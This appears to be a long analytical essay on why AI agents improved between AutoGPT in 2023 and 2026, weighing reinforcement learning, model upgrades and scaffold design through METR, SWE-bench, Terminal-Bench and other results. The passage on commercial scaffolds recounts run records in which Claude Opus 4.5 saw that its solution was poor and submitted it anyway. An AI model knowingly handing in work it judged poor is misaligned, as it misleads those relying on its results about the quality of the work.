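In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which could write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answered. People had been prompting models to think step by step since 2022, but OpenAI trained o1 to do it. A model trained only by imitation would have tended to go wrong as its reasoning got longer. Reinforcement learning made long reasoning more dependable, and long reasoning let models solve harder problems, which gave the training more successes to reinforce.

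The Chinese company DeepSeek described how this happened in its R1 model, released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1 on difficult maths and programming problems and scored its answers automatically. As training went on, R1 wrote longer and longer reasoning and began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. DeepSeek had not programmed this behaviour, though it wasn't entirely new, since the text R1 learned from in pretraining must have included plenty of people changing their minds.

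AutoGPT's prompt had also asked for self-criticism, but GPT-4 often changed right answers to wrong ones when it followed that instruction. R1 learned to check its work more usefully through training, which lowered its score when revisions spoiled correct answers and reinforced the habit of revising when it fixed errors.

Another result bears more directly on agents, which constantly run into situations nobody planned for. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities trained a model on new problems by either imitation or reinforcement learning. Imitation usually worked faster on problems like those in the training set. On less familiar problems, the models trained by imitation got worse as training continued, while those trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well as on the familiar ones.

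### Tools and longer memories

Companies can train a model to use tools in the same way, by letting it search or run code and then scoring the final answer. AutoGPT, by contrast, had relied on GPT-4 to work out when each command would help.

Document search shows the difference. In 2023 many companies wanted chatbots that could answer questions about their internal files. The usual system ran one search, pasted the results into the prompt and asked the model for an answer, so if the search missed the right document, the answer was usually poor. A newer model can read the results, change the search and try again, perhaps 20 or even 100 times. "Deep research" products do this for five or ten minutes and then write a report. This is close to the headphone report that AutoGPT was supposed to produce, and it uses the same loop, but the model now stays on the question long enough to finish.

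Context windows also grew, but too early to be the whole explanation. In November 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with a window of 128,000 tokens, nearly 16 times as large as that of the standard GPT-4 that ran AutoGPT. GPT-4o had a window of the same size, but its time horizon was still about five minutes.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, even though the timing suggests a link. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI progress sped up on several measures around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It also warns that these measures lean towards programming and maths, which suit reinforcement learning best. The models that saved StackBlitz's product came out a few months before o1, so long reasoning can't explain that success. Better conventional post-training might explain it, or better pretrained models.

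More reinforcement learning did not produce a single large jump either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought that companies might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 if they greatly expanded it. They did expand it, and he judged that progress was somewhat faster than before, without very large jumps. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable part of computing budgets and companies can no longer multiply it so cheaply.

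### The old loop with new models

METR's tests are the clearest example of an old loop doing new work, because one of the scaffolds they use is ReAct, the 2022 forerunner of AutoGPT's loop. METR also uses more elaborate scaffolds, including the commercial programs Claude Code and Codex, and picks whichever suits the model.

But the goals are very different from AutoGPT's. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and the run has a fixed limit. Nobody helps the agent while it works, although METR's staff first try the model on a few practice tasks and adjust the scaffold to fix failures unrelated to ability. AutoGPT's users had to make such adjustments themselves, usually in the middle of a real job.

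OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, is closer to AutoGPT in spirit. It connects to calendars, messages and files, and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. It collected more than 80,000 GitHub stars within days. *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw*, a newsletter article comparing the two programs, concludes that the main difference is the underlying models, which are now good enough.

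Its best example is the same task that Sequoia Capital used in 2023 to explain what an autonomous agent would be. A user asked OpenClaw to book a restaurant. The booking website had no tables, so the agent found and downloaded software that could speak, called the restaurant and made the reservation. AutoGPT could also search the web and run code, so in principle it could have tried something similar. But it lacked a model that would detect that the first approach had failed and find a sensible second one.

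This is an anecdote, retold by a company that sells more closely managed agents, and AutoGPT had impressive anecdotes too. The AI researcher Jim Fan warned in 2023 that most of AutoGPT's best demonstrations were "heavily cherry-picked". The article gives no success rate for OpenClaw. It does repeat complaints that AutoGPT's users would have recognised, including a post about an agent that spent $1,100 on tokens in a day and, with a fresh context window the next morning, had no record of what the money had bought. At AutoGPT's 24 cents a step, spending that much would have taken more than 4,500 steps.

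OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives the fullest account of what agents do in daily work. OpenAI's researchers hand programming and experiments to agents, and by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. Many researchers had four or more agents running at once, and some of those agents had started others, much as AutoGPT's agents were meant to do with the "start_agent" command.

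By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, according to the follow-up *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

| | AutoGPT, 2023 | METR's test agents | OpenClaw | OpenAI's research agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical goal | Increase the user's net worth | Finish a defined software task | Run an errand or build an app | Write code, or launch and watch a training run |
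| Tools | Web search, files, code | Whatever the task requires | The user's computer and accounts | OpenAI's code and research systems |
| Who judges the result | The user | A scoring program, with human checks | The user | The researcher who set the task |
| Help along the way | Approval of each command, unless switched off | None | Varies with the user | Frequent on longer tasks |
| Cost | About $12 for 50 long steps | Varies by model and task | One report of $1,100 in a day | $2,400 a day for the median researcher |

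All four agents run the same basic loop, so the newer ones differ from AutoGPT less than the table suggests. The most successful examples also have some way to check whether the work is right, either by a person or automatically. An OpenAI researcher who asks for code can usually recognise bad code, but AutoGPT's users usually couldn't recognise a bad plan for getting rich.

### How far the success reaches

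The 80% horizon is a better guide than the 50% horizon to what an agent can do unattended, because most people would not employ an assistant who fails half the time. For GPT-5, the 80% horizon was less than a fifth of the 50% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, it was about four hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, while the 50% horizon was already near the limit of what METR's tasks can usefully measure.

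Agents also do worse in real work than on METR's tasks. In September OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The share that agents finished without help has since risen quickly:

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
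|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI estimates both the length of each task and whether the agent succeeded, so these figures are less solid than a test score. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) highlights OpenAI's caveat that some of the rise may also have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to hand over. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents managed 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models.

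If the figures are taken at face value, OpenAI's agents still failed slightly more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026. By METR's January figures, GPT-5 had reached a 50% time horizon in that range more than a year earlier.

Naam thinks the gap discredits the usual charts. Using company data, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague requests and broken tools. He calculates that forecasts based on METR's chart are 33 times too high for OpenAI.

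That multiple compares the 16 minutes with a projected horizon of about nine hours, which METR has not measured. The four hours for Claude Mythos Preview is about 15 times as long as the 16 minutes. METR would expect some of this gap, because its human times come from people who are new to the task. Naam acknowledges that an expert who already knows the code might be as much as ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could easily take one of METR's contractors two hours.

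The rest of the gap probably exists because real work is messier than the tests. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program to score them, and the group has found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the whole result. In its November tests, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

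Increasing someone's net worth is that kind of goal. Agent loops in 2026 can do many of the individual jobs that AutoGPT's users wanted done, such as writing a market report or building a website, but nobody has shown that they can reliably run a business unsupervised.

### What the dates can't settle

The dates fit the idea that AutoGPT needed better models, but they also fit other explanations. Between 2023 and 2026, developers also learned to write better prompts, built more dependable tools and chose tasks with clearer goals. METR picks a suitable scaffold for each model and fixes any scaffold that causes needless failures, so each point on its chart shows the combined performance of a model and its scaffold.

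Some evidence does point to better models as the cause. Understanding AI observes that newer search agents get better results with less scaffolding than older ones needed, which is hard to explain if the results depend mostly on scaffolding. METR also found only small differences when it moved the same models from one testing system to another. But those two systems were designed to do the same job, and AutoGPT's scores on GAIA had already shown that a poor scaffold can keep a model from doing much of what it can. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change either the model or the scaffold while keeping the other the same.

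## How much of an agent's success comes from the model, and how much from the scaffold?

Most of the improvement since 2023 seems to come from the models. But among agents built in the same year, changing the scaffold can raise a score about as much as upgrading to the next version of the model, and it can change the cost of a task far more.

### Two kinds of comparison

Researchers can separate the effects of the model and the scaffold by running one model in several scaffolds, or several models in one scaffold. The most informative design runs every model in every scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores that happen to fit this pattern for two OpenAI models and two scaffolds. The scores come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The scaffolds are Terminus 2,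 which works with many companies' models, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's own programming agent.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 | 35.2% | 54.0% | 18.8 points |
| Codex CLI | 49.6% | 62.9% | 13.3 points |
| Gain from Codex CLI | 14.4 points | 8.9 points | |

Switching to both GPT-5.2 and Codex CLI raised the score by 27.7 points. The model accounts for 18.8 of those points (68%) if it is upgraded first, but only 13.3 (48%) if the scaffold is changed first. Both calculations are correct. The two changes presumably fix some of the same failures, so each adds less once the other is in place, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

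*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and luck between repeated runs. Applied to the four scores above, leaving out luck, this method attributes 64% of the variation to the model, 34% to the scaffold and 2% to their interaction. But those shares hold only for these two models and two scaffolds. Adding GPT-4 to the table would probably raise the model's share, and adding a scaffold that barely worked would raise the scaffold's.

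The leaderboard has larger gaps, both between models and between scaffolds. GPT-5.5 scored 82.2% in Codex CLI, 32.6 points above GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to 76.4% in the Meta-Harness scaffold. However, teams choose which results to submit and may have tuned their scaffolds for the test, so controlled experiments are better evidence.

### GPT-4 in four scaffolds

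METR published such an experiment in March 2024. It is the most useful for judging AutoGPT because METR tested AutoGPT alongside its own scaffolds.

METR describes the 195 tasks, which fall into 12 groups, as moderately easy. An agent might have to repair a faulty server, build a simple web service or reproduce a small online game. Question-answering tasks, including 49 from GAIA, made up more than half of the weight. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

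METR built four scaffolds, each more elaborate than the last:

- The basic scaffold had a short prompt and let the model run system commands and Python code.
- The chat scaffold used OpenAI's message format and its built-in way of calling tools.
- The "all tools" scaffold added web browsing, file editing, image input and tools for structured reasoning.
- The most elaborate scaffold also had the model propose eight possible actions at every step. Another copy of the model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose the best one.

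METR ran the basic scaffold with three versions of GPT-4: the pretrained model, the version OpenAI released in March 2023, and the June 2023 update. All three had the same pretraining, so the differences between them come from OpenAI's post-training.

| Scaffold | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pretrained GPT-4 | 5% ± 2 |
| Basic | GPT-4, June 2023 | 30% ± 6 |
| Most elaborate | GPT-4, June 2023 | 38% ± 6 |

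By METR's unrounded figures, post-training raised the score by 26 points, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR's own improvements added 8 more points, which was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error are independent, their true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points.

With the same model, AutoGPT performed noticeably worse than the basic scaffold, which had little more than a short prompt and two tools. METR used an AutoGPT release from August 2023, before the project turned into a platform, and modified it to run on METR's own system. LangChain's version of ReAct also performed noticeably worse than the basic scaffold, even after METR replaced the parts that ran commands and code.

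METR's changes to AutoGPT may have introduced faults that account for some of its shortfall. But the result agrees with GAIA, where AutoGPT also scored below GPT-4 alone on the longer questions. METR concluded that it is "easy to accidentally worsen performance" with a slightly different prompt or scaffold.

A simpler program would therefore probably have worked better for AutoGPT's users, but still not well. GPT-4 failed 70% of the tasks in the basic scaffold, and 62% after about another year of work on the scaffold.

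METR explains why its estimates could be too high or too low. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so a better prompt might have narrowed the 26-point gap. For some groups of tasks, it first checked that an agent using GPT-4 Turbo had some success, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of roughly that ability.

However, METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it didn't use obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations. It expected that considerable improvement was still possible. The 8 points also didn't come purely from better scaffolding, since the most elaborate version relied on a specially trained second model.

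### Commercial scaffolds against plain ones

METR returned to the question in February 2026 because some people doubted that its plain scaffolds showed the full ability of the newest models. It compared Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5's in Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold METR had developed. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. The program carries out only the highest-rated proposal.

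To allow for luck, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither looked better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it looked somewhat worse, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The commercial products may have done no better because people mostly use them interactively and check the work as it goes along, while METR's agents had to work alone. According to the records of the runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

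METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the result barely changed. But its adapted versions of the two products were still rough, and GPT-5-Codex, a related OpenAI model, might have used Codex better than GPT-5 did. The comparison could also easily have missed a moderate gain, because METR's time horizon estimates have wide confidence intervals, and running both scaffolds on the same tasks removes only some of that uncertainty.

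Another test of the same model came out differently. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold, and 55.4% in Claude Code. METR's tasks cover more than programming, which may explain part of the disagreement. The standardised scaffold may also be worse than METR's version of ReAct.

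### One simple loop with successive models

The mini-SWE-agent program is the best example of the opposite comparison, in which the scaffold stays the same and the model changes. It comes from the team behind SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. The model can only type commands, and the team calls the program "just a simple ReAct agent loop". Its core is about 100 lines of code, even shorter than BabyAGI. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) gives a figure of about 9,000 lines, presumably for the whole package.

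In mid-2025 the best score with mini-SWE-agent's loop was 65%, using Claude Sonnet 4, while most of the more elaborate agents reached about 70%. That August, SWE-bench (2025) reported that GPT-5 did about as well as Sonnet 4 and that Claude Opus 4 was still ahead of both. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent at an average of $1.29 per problem, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored above 96%.

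In just over a year, the best model's failure rate in this loop fell from 35% to 3%. The SWE-bench team says it makes general fixes and clarifies the prompt but does not tune the setup for higher scores, so the models probably account for nearly all of the gain. Some of the gain may not reflect greater ability, because the problems are public and newer models may have been trained on the solutions.

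The team's earlier program, SWE-agent, raised GPT-4's scores by giving it special commands for viewing and editing files. The newer models don't need them for these problems. This is good evidence that a plain loop is enough for a strong model when the task is well defined, but AutoGPT's tasks seldom were well defined.

### The case for the scaffold

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026). They analyse results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents on a range of tests. The leaderboard typically runs each model in a general scaffold and in one made for the particular test.

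The researchers first predicted each agent's accuracy from its cost and the test it took. They then added either the model or the scaffold, to see which improved the prediction more:

logit(accuracy) = a + b × log(cost) + test effect + (model effect *or* scaffold effect)

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts nearly five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Each effect is a fixed amount that the regression adds for a particular test, model or scaffold.

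Cost and the choice of test alone explained about 52% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the scaffolds explained more of the remaining variation than adding the models did. In the strongest cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost, a saving that would have cut a $12 AutoGPT run to 12 cents. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch saves roughly as much as two years of falling prices.

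The regression holds cost constant, so it measures something different from METR's experiments. Better models often cost more per token. If a model scores higher and costs more, the regression attributes part of its advantage to cost rather than to the model. The same happens to a scaffold that scores higher by using more tokens. The regression's estimates are therefore closer to a measure of value for money than of what an agent can do.

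The data also favour the scaffolds in a less obvious way, because most of them appear on only one test. The estimated effect of a specialised scaffold has to fit only its results on that test, while a model's single effect has to fit its results on all its tests, even if it is good at programming and poor at using websites. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), another analysis of agent leaderboards, had a related problem. It removed one combination of test and scaffold at a time and found that its estimate of the scaffold effect was among the least stable, because most scaffolds occurred in only one test.

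Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They call the work a first pass, and Claude Opus did the data analysis under their guidance. Most comparisons use the same general scaffold as a baseline, and many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better still against a baseline with no tools. The specialised scaffolds may also suit their own tests too closely to help elsewhere.

The costs are also imperfect. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page, they leave out savings from caching, the discount companies give for text a model has already processed. This makes a scaffold that resends the whole history at every step look more expensive than it is.

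The finding least affected by these problems is that scaffolds suit some models and not others. On GAIA, moving from the general scaffold to a specialised one made some models cheaper and more accurate, and made others worse. Two randomly chosen models had only about a 58% chance of ranking in the same order in both scaffolds, when 50% would mean no relationship. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models in four scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2 and also found that the best scaffold depended on the model. The Pi scaffold had the highest average across the four models, but it led OpenCode by only 1.3 points. The model MiniMax did best in OpenCode, scoring 18 points higher than in DeepAgents, but DeepSeek's model had its best average in DeepAgents.

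### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

One of the widest gaps between scaffolds running the same model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing what stays in the model's context. The foundation, which runs the test, uses the lower figure to compare Astra with other companies' models.

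Both scores are valid, but the 62.7% measures how Astra does under the same conditions as its rivals, while the 99.9% measures how well it can do with a scaffold that suits it. The 37-point gap is far larger than any METR measured between Claude Code and ReAct. It also shows that what a scaffold lets a model keep can still matter as much as it did for BabyAGI.

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) investigated why specialised scaffolds help on these games by comparing a general agent built on Codex with one he had made for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent scored higher with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although it supplied no extra rules or solutions.

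One difference was how the agents restarted a game after losing. The general agent left this to the model, which had instructions for restarting but did not always use them well. When Rodionov had the program restart the game automatically instead, the general agent closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap.

Rodionov also changed one instruction to encourage the model to stop and report when it was in difficulty. The program then reminded the model of the goal and let it continue, without giving advice about the game. This raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and how long it reasoned, but made little difference on Terminal-Bench. The improved agents used more tokens, so Rodionov can't say how much of the gain came from better procedure and how much from extra computing. In his earlier studies of the same games, a stronger model or more reasoning often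 helped more than switching scaffolds.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because some studies measure cost and others measure accuracy. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) measured both, running three openly available models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model's share is small partly because the study compared only three models, all recent.

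For Kimi K3, the scaffold had a much larger effect on token use than on success. The model used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold. A regression that includes token use could therefore show a large scaffold effect where one based only on success shows almost none.

A bad scaffold can bring any model's score close to zero, but a good one can't raise it beyond what the model is able to do. Differences should therefore be small when a study compares only competent scaffolds, as METR's did in 2026, and large when it includes a poorly suited one, as METR's did with AutoGPT in 2024. Specialised scaffolds can still add a good deal when a test involves something unusual that a general scaffold handles badly, such as restarting a game.

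Scaffolds also can help most when a model succeeds about half the time. If a better scaffold doubled the odds of success, a 50% completion rate would rise to 67%, but a 1% rate would rise only to 2% and a 97% rate only to 98.5%. GPT-4 scored zero on GAIA's hardest questions even when people chose its plugins, while Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent scores so high that a better scaffold could add only three points.

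It is less clear whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds in general. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long programming jobs, found that they do. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3% in one scaffold and 32.2% in another, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10 points between scaffolds. Both Opus 4.6 scores were far below 100%, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the small gap between them.

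Starace (2026) predicted the same pattern in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registering the prediction before collecting data, but didn't find it. He ran five models in a ReAct loop and in two scaffolds that planned separately. On Level 2, excluding runs affected by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, the largest gap of the five models. GPT-5.5, also a leading model, had a gap of only 6 points.

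In Starace's study, however, the model had to operate a web browser in the ReAct loop, while the other two scaffolds gave it a search tool. That difference may explain much of the gap. He also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made separate planning more useful than it would normally be.

Some reported differences are probably luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points, or four tasks. But when the researchers repeated one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs with the same settings, its score rose from 73% to 87%.

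Comparing the best scaffold with the worst makes this problem worse. If four identical scaffolds had a 65% chance of success on each of 15 tasks, the best would beat the worst by about 25 points on average. The expected gap would be smaller if the model always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others, but 15 tasks are still too few for a firm conclusion.

Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's may become harder as companies develop the two together. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude. They found very high scores for that combination on one test, though they can't show that joint development was the reason. If it was, some of the gain can't be credited to either one alone. AutoGPT's developers, by contrast, could change only their program, not GPT-4.

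### The tests that are missing

The most direct test of AutoGPT would be to run its 2023 code with a model from 2026, which none of the comparisons above does. METR's AutoGPT ran on GPT-4, and mini-SWE-agent shares AutoGPT's basic cycle but not its database or its instructions for self-criticism. Anyone running the test would have to decide how much of the original to preserve. Keeping AutoGPT's limit on old messages, for example, would handicap a model that can take in far more text than GPT-4.

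The reverse test, running GPT-4 in a 2026 scaffold, has become very difficult. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives a shutdown date of 26 March 2026 for the original GPT-4, which AutoGPT first used, and 23 October 2026 for the June 2023 version in METR's experiment. By November, OpenAI no longer listed GPT-4 among the models awaiting shutdown. OpenAI never released the model for others to run themselves, though it says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

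GPT-4o is the nearest substitute, since its time horizon was only slightly longer than GPT-4's. In WebOperator's list of WebArena scores, an agent using GPT-4o scores more than three times as high as the best GPT-4 agent of 2023. GPT-4o may be better at using websites than its time horizon suggests, but a gap that large probably means scaffolds for web tasks have improved a good deal. Running GPT-4o in the 2023 scaffold would show how much. Researchers can do this through OpenAI's standard service until 14 January 2027, when the company plans to shut down the remaining versions of the model.

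## Which cheap ideas did get much more out of the same models?

The ideas that worked immediately mostly asked a model for short pieces of work it could already do fairly often, or had a computer check the results. Five examples from 2022 to 2024 raised scores sharply while leaving the underlying model unchanged, as AutoGPT did. Two of them also used loops much like AutoGPT's, so neither the lack of extra training nor the loop can explain why AutoGPT did badly.

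### Writing out the steps

By 2022 researchers often put a few solved examples in a prompt to show a model what kind of answer they wanted. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the intermediate steps to each solution. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys two cans of 3. The solution works out that two cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, where the usual format would give only the answer, 11. After eight such examples, the model wrote out similar steps for a new problem before answering it.

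The researchers tried this on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems on which GPT-4's self-criticism later failed. The score of Google's PaLM 540B, which has 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. GPT-3's rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. PaLM's score narrowly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 trained for these problems and a second model trained to check its answers.

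The gain came from writing out the reasoning before the answer, not just from producing more text. LaMDA, another Google model, scored 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. It scored 6.4% when the prompt made it write a row of dots before the answer, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting costs more to run than a direct answer because it produces longer answers. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put its running cost at about ten times that of a direct answer.

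Like an AutoGPT run, a written chain of reasoning is a series of steps that each depend on the earlier ones, but it is much shorter. If a typical problem takes four steps, PaLM's 56.9% accuracy implies about 87% reliability per step. At that rate, a 50-step task would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts.

### Voting on the answer

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because it usually chooses each word with some randomness. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model answer each question 40 times, writing out its reasoning each time, and took the most common final answer.

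Self-consistency, which samples many chain-of-thought answers to a question and keeps the most common final answer, raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. With 40 samples per question, it costs about 40 times as much to run as ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and perhaps 400 times as much as asking for a direct answer.

Voting helped even LaMDA, which rose from 17.1% to 27.7% although it got most of the problems wrong. A maths problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so if the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with well under half the votes.

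The vote also doesn't require the model to judge its own answers well. The researchers tried giving more weight to the answers that PaLM had rated as more probable, and the score barely changed (74.1%). PaLM gave nearly the same probability to all its answers, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones very well. GPT-4 had much the same weakness when used as a critic.

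Counting answers to find the most common one works only when answers can match. Forty attempts at a sum can produce the same number, but forty reports on the best headphones would all be different. AutoGPT's users mostly wanted reports and plans, so to use this method they would first have needed a way to decide which reports agreed.

### Testing code and trying again

Reflexion, the method that made no tools in the Minecraft experiments, did considerably better at programming. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short program and up to six tests for it. A computer then ran the tests. If any failed, GPT-4 explained what had gone wrong and tried again with that explanation in its prompt.

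| Programming test | GPT-4, one attempt | GPT-4 with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, in Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems, in Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, in Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, in Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| 40 hard LeetCode problems, in Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming exercises, and LeetCode is a website where people practise for job interviews. The LeetCode score doubled, but only from three problems solved to six.

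The number of model calls depends on how often the program fails its tests. Each problem needs at least two calls, one for the program and one for the tests. Every retry adds two more, for the explanation and the new program. On HumanEval, most first attempts were already right, so removing more than half of the errors took few extra calls.

Unlike the Reflexion experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised, these didn't use the correct answers to decide when to stop. GPT-4 wrote its own tests and never received the official ones. This makes the check only partly external, because running the code shows reliably whether it passes a test, but the test itself may be wrong.

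Bad tests probably explain the drop on MBPP in Python. Of the programs that failed GPT-4's own tests there, 59% were correct, so in most of these cases the loop had GPT-4 repair working code. Unless the drop was chance, GPT-4 must have broken some correct programs. Shinn and colleagues point out that 16.3% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, but submitting a wrong first attempt leaves the score where it would have been without the loop.

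The researchers also removed parts of the method on the 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% without the method and 68% with both its tests and its written explanations. Without the tests, it solved 52%, a drop much like those in other studies where it criticised its own answers. With tests but no explanations, it solved 60%. Each change from 60% is only four problems, so the results are suggestive at best, but they fit the view that GPT-4 could repair its mistakes once something else had found them.

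### Tools made for a model

SWE-agent is the closest of the five to AutoGPT. It runs a ReAct-style loop, and its designers focused on the commands the model could use.

They tested it on *SWE-bench*, the set of real software problems. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects. They kept 2,294 that resolved a reported problem and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The model receives the report and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to write a fix that passes the tests.

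In the first experiments, a search program picked out files that seemed relevant and the model wrote its fix in one go. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the problems this way. Finding the right file was only part of the difficulty, because GPT-4 solved 3.4% even when the researchers showed it the lines that needed changing and the 15 lines on either side.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argue that language models are a new kind of computer user and need tools designed for them. A person can ignore a screenful of irrelevant text, but for a model all of it takes up the context window and may be distracting. They watched where GPT-4 Turbo went wrong and designed around it:

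- The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers.
- A search returns at most 50 results, and a broader one gets a message suggesting something more specific.
- One command replaces a range of lines and immediately displays the result.
- A syntax checker rejects any edit that would break the file, and tells the model why.
- The program shortens all but the last five results to a single line each.

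GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the full set with these tools. The researchers also compared several set-ups on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 simpler problems:

| Set-up with GPT-4 Turbo | Problems solved | Average cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, using retrieved files | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with ordinary commands, no worked example | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Loop with ordinary commands and a worked example | 11.00% | $1.46 |
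| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 |

The special tools added 7 points over a loop that used ordinary commands, but the gain depended on their details. Removing the syntax checker lowered the score from 18% to 15%, and displaying whole files instead of 100 lines lowered it to 12.7%. A search tool that showed results one at a time, as many editors do for people, was worse than no search tool (12.0% against 15.7%), because GPT-4 Turbo kept going through every result until it used up its budget or context window.

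The costs in the table leave out failed runs, which were more common and more expensive. On the full set, successful runs averaged $1.59 and failed ones about $2.52. Including failed runs, each working fix cost roughly $19. Single answers cost 13 cents each but succeeded so rarely that each fix cost about $10. SWE-agent solved more than nine times as many problems at about twice the price per fix.

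### Thousands of attempts

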